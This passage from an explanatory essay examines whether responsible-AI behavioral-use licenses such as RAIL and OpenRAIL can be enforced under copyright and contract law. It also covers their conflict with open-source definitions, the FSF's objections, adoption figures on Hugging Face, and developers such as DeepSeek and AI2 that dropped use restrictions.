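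They also consider whether a developer could rely on rights in something other than the weights. The training data might count as a creative compilation, but gathering whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but users can run the weights with other software. A developer could also argue that the model contains copies of text the developer owns. AI companies are unlikely to try this, because the authors and artists suing them have been making the same argument.

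Even if copyright did protect the weights, a court could easily treat the ban on false information as a promise, or covenant, rather than a condition of the license, which would leave only a contract claim. In a 2010 case about the video game company Blizzard, a federal appeals court looked for a connection between the broken term and the rights that copyright grants. That connection would be weak here because lying about a clinic has little to do with copying a model.

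**Who agreed to the contract.** A contract claim would avoid both problems, but only against someone who accepted the terms. For online terms, American courts often treat a conspicuous link as enough to show acceptance, and a button that users must click before downloading is better. But people regularly upload copies of open models with the terms changed or missing. The poster in the example downloaded one of these copies and never agreed to the terms. The developer might have a claim against the person who removed them, but that person didn't write the posts.

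**Federal limits on contract claims.** Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. It can do so even when the material isn't protected by copyright, because Congress left such material free for the public to copy. So a developer can't simply use a contract to recreate copyright protection.

Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties is different enough from copyright to remain enforceable, and many courts follow it. The federal appeals court in New York is less willing to enforce such contracts. In 2022 it rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which did not own the lyrics but tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal judge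 in California refused to let the social media company X use its terms to build a "private copyright system" over posts its users owned.

Behavioral-use clauses are more likely than most terms to survive a challenge that copyright law overrides them. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign by copying social media posts into ChatGPT and pasting the answers back. The copying would weaken OpenAI's contract claim, but a ban on disinformation concerns the purpose of the copying, which copyright law doesn't cover. They think narrow, specific restrictions like this might survive, but bans on building competing models probably won't.

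The developer's best claim is for breach of contract, but the poster never agreed to a contract. A copyright claim could be brought against the poster without one, but copyright probably doesn't cover the weights.

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. European courts do enforce open-source licenses for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues mention a French appeals court that awarded substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL. That is encouraging for developers who license source code, but it doesn't settle whether anyone owns the weights. Dodds adds that international reuse makes a license harder to write and enforce.

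### The missing lawsuits

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sued anyone for breaking responsible-use terms, although people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its license would almost certainly prohibit. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. That suit relied on California's business law, not on the models' licenses.

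Meta came closest to enforcing its terms when it sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of the original LLaMA. The dispute was about who could have the model, not how people used it, and Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

The cost of a lawsuit can't fully explain the lack of enforcement, because some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that the companies also fear winning, because they train their models on text from other people's websites, sometimes possibly against those sites' terms, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could hurt them. A lone developer doesn't have this conflict of interest but lacks a legal department to enforce a license.

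Henderson and Lemley cite earlier challenges to the enforceability of these terms, including lawyer Kate Downing's 2023 article "AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible."

### Deterrence and help for small developers

The main reply to all this is that a license can work without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues expect corporate lawyers to steer their employers away from forbidden uses, and Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can deter people surprisingly well. The threat only works on people who read the terms and can be found and held to account. Henderson and Lemley mention research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them.

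Dodds answers that bad actors will ignore licenses. A marketing firm asked to produce the vaccine posts might well refuse after reading the license, but an anonymous poster with a grudge against the clinic would not read it.

Restrictions can also discourage legitimate work, because many of the people who take license terms most seriously don't need to be deterred. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Meta's Llama 3.2 license, which forbids circumventing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A careful safety researcher may avoid the model because of this term, while a criminal ignores it.

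Mitchell thinks a better license could pose a more credible threat. It would clearly require users to agree to the restrictions, oblige anyone who passes on the model to enforce them and report suspected violations, and let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves. This last change would help the clinic most, since it has a stronger reason to sue than the developer does, but the clinic would still need a defendant who had agreed to the contract. The duty to enforce might also drive away the volunteers and small teams for whom Contractor and colleagues designed their proposal.

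For developers without money, Contractor and colleagues propose communities that would keep a public list of violations, with the date, what happened and how the violator responded. They admit that naming and shaming may achieve little by itself. The list would also help volunteer lawyers choose cases, such as those where one company has broken several licenses or several companies have broken the same clause. This is the most practical answer for a lone developer facing a large corporation, because it spreads the cost and helps the lawyers show a pattern of violations. But somebody has to detect the violations first, and volunteer lawyers can't make up for a missing copyright or contract. Nearly three years after the conference, McDuff and colleagues were still recommending wider use of tools for collecting public complaints.

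## Choosing between use restrictions and open source

A developer who adds a behavioral-use clause to a license can no longer accurately call the work open source. Even if nobody ever breaks the clause, some people will avoid the project and others won't be able to combine its code with their own. Contractor and colleagues thought getting people to adopt these licenses was perhaps the biggest challenge for their proposal. They cite research finding that permissive licenses attract more community contributions and that people may abandon competing projects with stricter terms.

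### Why a restricted license is not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for licenses. Criterion 6 forbids any restriction on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples of such fields. A license that bans use for surveillance or medical advice does not meet this criterion.

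The free software movement reaches the same result from four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose ("freedom 0"), to study how it works, to redistribute it, and to distribute modified versions.

Contractor and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the JSON license. They acknowledge that its "Good, not Evil" sentence violates the Open Source Definition because it restricts use. The GNU Project, which develops a free operating system, also rejects the license in *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*. The Project concedes that the sentence may be unenforceable but won't assume that it is. A developer therefore can't defend a use restriction as harmless by arguing that no court would enforce it.

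More careful drafting wouldn't make use restrictions compatible with open source, because even a requirement to obey the law disqualifies a license. The GNU Project rejected an old license for the programming system Squeak because it required users in every country to follow US export controls. OSI allows a license to include a reminder about export laws, but not to make obeying them a license term. Nearly all the licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared in 2024 had a clause against breaking the law, which would disqualify them even without their other restrictions.

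This strictness makes more sense given how long a license can last. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a license that barred the South African police from using it. The restriction remained after apartheid ended, and people who had built on the program still had to include the restriction in their own versions.

OSI says it wrote criterion 6 mainly to stop licenses from excluding commercial users, though the criterion itself is broader. OpenRAIL licenses allow commercial use, so they fit that purpose even though they violate the criterion's wording. That is a good reason to consider them closer to open source than research-only licenses are. They still aren't open source, and the criterion's example of genetic research suggests that OSI meant to protect more than business use.

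OSI also objects to licenses that require an explicit act of agreement, such as clicking a button, because some ways of distributing software can't include one. But a click is among the best evidence that someone accepted a contract. A developer who requires a click to make the restrictions easier to enforce moves even further from open source.

### Combining restricted and open-source work

A developer who builds a speech recognizer on someone else's code can forbid the recognizer's use for surveillance only if the code's license allows such a restriction.

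If that code is under version 3 of the GPL, the developer can't add the restriction, because copyleft protects the freedom to use the code for surveillance. If the developer adds the ban anyway, users can probably ignore it, because GPL version 3 lets them remove a "further restriction" attached to the code. The AGPL, a related license for software used over a network, has the same clause. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, discusses this clause in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) as a defense against programs with advertising that users aren't allowed to remove.

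If the code is under Apache 2.0, the developer can add the ban, because Apache lets people release derivatives under new terms as long as they keep certain notices. But the ban would cover only the developer's version. Anyone could still use the original code for surveillance.

Code under a RAIL can't easily move into open source projects. An Apache project that includes it has to keep the restrictions on that code, and a GPL project can't include it at all. Developers who want other projects to reuse their code have a strong reason to leave the restrictions out. This matters less for model weights, which people usually distribute separately from the program that runs them.

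Contractor and colleagues add that company lawyers would have to review use restrictions before approving the software. They rely on this review to deter misuse, but it also gives a company with harmless plans a reason to choose a different project.

### The case for unrestricted use

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, makes the fullest argument against use restrictions in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He had ordinary software in mind, such as text editors and compilers.

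Stallman first argues that restrictions achieve little. A license condition against fraud adds nothing in a country where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail because governments often condone torture, and a developer would have to enforce the license in those governments' courts.

He is surely right about governments. But many uses of AI fall between these two examples, because they are harmful but legal, and the companies that might try them want to avoid lawsuits.

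Stallman is more convincing about what would happen if restrictions became common. People disagree about ethics. The animal rights group PETA proposed a license that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. If each of the hundreds of components in an operating system had its own list of forbidden uses, users would have to check every list before starting a task. He thinks most people would give up and use proprietary systems.

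This is less of a problem for someone who has only one model's list of restrictions to read. It becomes serious when a developer merges several models or builds an application from many parts. Standard clauses would help, but every customized license makes the problem worse.

Stallman also thinks use restrictions would be wrong even if they worked. He compares them to selling a pen with conditions on what the buyer may write. In his view, developers can properly influence how people use a program by deciding which features to build. This is reasonable advice for someone writing a text editor but much less useful to the developer of a language model, because the same ability that helps a charity write a moving appeal also helps a scammer.

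The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman also founded, applied his position to RAILs in April 2026. Its licensing and compliance manager called the licenses nonfree and unethical in a blog post, which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes. The FSF objects that RAILs don't require developers to release what users need to control a machine learning system, including the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it. The FSF therefore sees the restrictions as marketing that makes a product seem ethical while its developer keeps power over users.

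RAILs don't require any of this, but neither do MIT and Apache 2.0, which the FSF accepts as free licenses. A developer can also publish everything on the FSF's list under a RAIL. The objection supports strong copyleft licenses, which the FSF recommends, but gives no reason to prefer a permissive license to a RAIL.

The FSF has good grounds for calling RAILs nonfree, because they deny freedom 0. Its claim that they are unethical is harder to support. According to the post's summary, which wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, any software license that denies users their freedom is unethical "by definition". But the FSF doesn't always equate nonfree with unethical. The news site FOSS Force reports that it considers a machine learning application nonfree unless the training data respects users' freedoms, but accepts that there may be valid moral reasons for some systems to be nonfree. If privacy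 can justify withholding data, the FSF needs to explain why preventing harm could never justify a use restriction.

Some Slashdot commenters pointed out that the GPL has restrictions too. But the GPL's conditions mainly concern distribution, so someone who only runs a GPL program can use it for anything. A RAIL's conditions also apply to people who only run the software.

### A separate category

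The people behind RAIL don't claim that their licenses are open source. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues wrote that they use the names RAIL and OpenRAIL specifically to make that distinction. They describe behavioral-use clauses as an option for developers and don't want to require them in every license. They also accept that people have "justified fears" that restrictions could slow progress or cause confusion about what is allowed.

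Most of the developers interviewed for the 2024 study hadn't set out to reject open source. Several had reviewed existing open-source licenses first. One found that Apache 2.0 was not "ML or LLM specific", and another needed terms that would suit datasets. Still, the name "OpenRAIL" was bound to cause some confusion, because OpenRAIL licenses aren't open source.

OSI heard from people who wanted to go further. It held a webinar on whether OpenRAIL licenses should count as open-source AI licenses, and it published *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, which asked whether to revisit the definitions of openness and "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open". Its author had studied how AI developers used openly licensed photographs to train face recognition systems, saw this as an unethical use of shared material, and argued that people should govern such datasets as a commons. The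 case for use restrictions is stronger for photographs than for models, because a photographer clearly owns a copyright and a model's developer may not.

McDuff and colleagues say the spread of behavioral-use licenses was part of the reason OSI began work on a definition of open-source AI. Version 1.0, released in 2024, keeps OSI's position by preserving the freedom to use a system for any purpose. It also requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and evaluation, and, where possible, the training data.

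According to McDuff and colleagues, very few models meet this definition. Most models under MIT or Apache licenses are only "open-weight", because their developers haven't released everything else that OSI requires. So dropping the use restrictions wouldn't make a model open source if its developer keeps the training data and code secret. It would still put the model under a familiar license that lets people combine it freely with other work, which may be what most developers want.

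Some public bodies prefer to keep the restrictions. PEReN, the French government's center of expertise for digital regulation, favors models that are highly open but have a license that "does not allow unethical usage".

### How many models have these licenses

McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face in both of their studies.

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
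|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 79,000 models under a RAIL are 12.1 percent of the almost 650,000 licensed models in the 2025 study. Their number nearly doubled after January 2024, but the total number of licensed models nearly quadrupled, from 174,163, and RAILs accounted for only about 8 percent of that increase.

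McDuff and colleagues conclude from their 2025 results that adoption is increasing. The number of models with these licenses did grow, but their share fell by half, and the share is a better guide to what developers prefer. In the same paper, they cite the earlier rise to over 20 percent as evidence of momentum and then describe 12.1 percent as "a sizable minority".

The two percentages are not perfectly comparable. Both leave out models without a license, which made up more than 60 percent of the 1.7 million models in the 2025 study, but the studies may have defined RAILs differently. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, the conference version of the 2024 study, lists 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license separately. Its categories add up to exactly 174,163, so its RAIL count can't include the Llama 2 models. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues did not distinguish RAILs from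 other licenses with behavioral-use clauses, and they named Llama and Google's Gemma as examples.

If the 12.1 percent includes models under the Llama and Gemma licenses, the comparable figure for January 2024 is 26 percent and the fall was slightly steeper. But the 2025 study may have counted some Llama and Gemma models in its "other" category. The share of models under neither a RAIL nor one of the main open-source licenses grew from about a fifth to just over a quarter. So the share under licenses called RAILs almost certainly fell, but the share under all licenses with behavioral-use clauses may have fallen much less.

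These figures also don't show how many developers chose a RAIL. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and uploads the result is supposed to keep its restrictions, whatever they think of them. In January 2024, text-to-image models were the most common type under behavioral-use licenses, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Much of the early growth may therefore come from a single decision by Stable Diffusion's developers. The later fall could similarly mean that people had started building on models with permissive licenses without changing their minds about use restrictions.

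At their peak in January 2024, RAILs were the second most common type of license but ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

By 2025, the licenses for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Tencent's Hunyuan-large and the Falcon models included behavioral restrictions, while Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had open-source licenses without them. IBM and Microsoft, where Contractor and McDuff worked at the time of the proposal, had not adopted behavioral use licensing for Granite or Phi.

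Microsoft instead uses the guidance it publishes with Phi to tell users to follow the law and ask them to think carefully about high-risk uses. This avoids the compatibility problems and still warns people about the model's limits. But the guidance has no more legal force than the ethics guidelines that Contractor and colleagues considered inadequate.

### Developers who changed their licenses

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 language model under a license with behavioral-use clauses. It then released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under the MIT license, which has no such clauses. R1 was better at difficult reasoning, so a lower capacity for harm is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek dropped the restrictions.

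AI2 made a similar change with Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. It first released Dolma under one of its ImpACT licenses, then switched to ODC-By, an open data license that requires credit but doesn't restrict use. McDuff and colleagues say the switch enabled AI2 to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Contractor and colleagues had hoped that data contributors would help resolve such conflicts between licenses, but AI2 resolved this one by removing the restrictions on the data.

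McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's developers started with a behavioral-use license, switched to an open-source license, and later returned to use restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues think these changes show developers struggling with the uncertainty that use restrictions bring. That is plausible, but they don't quote any developers on their reasons. DeepSeek may instead have wanted as many people as possible to use R1.
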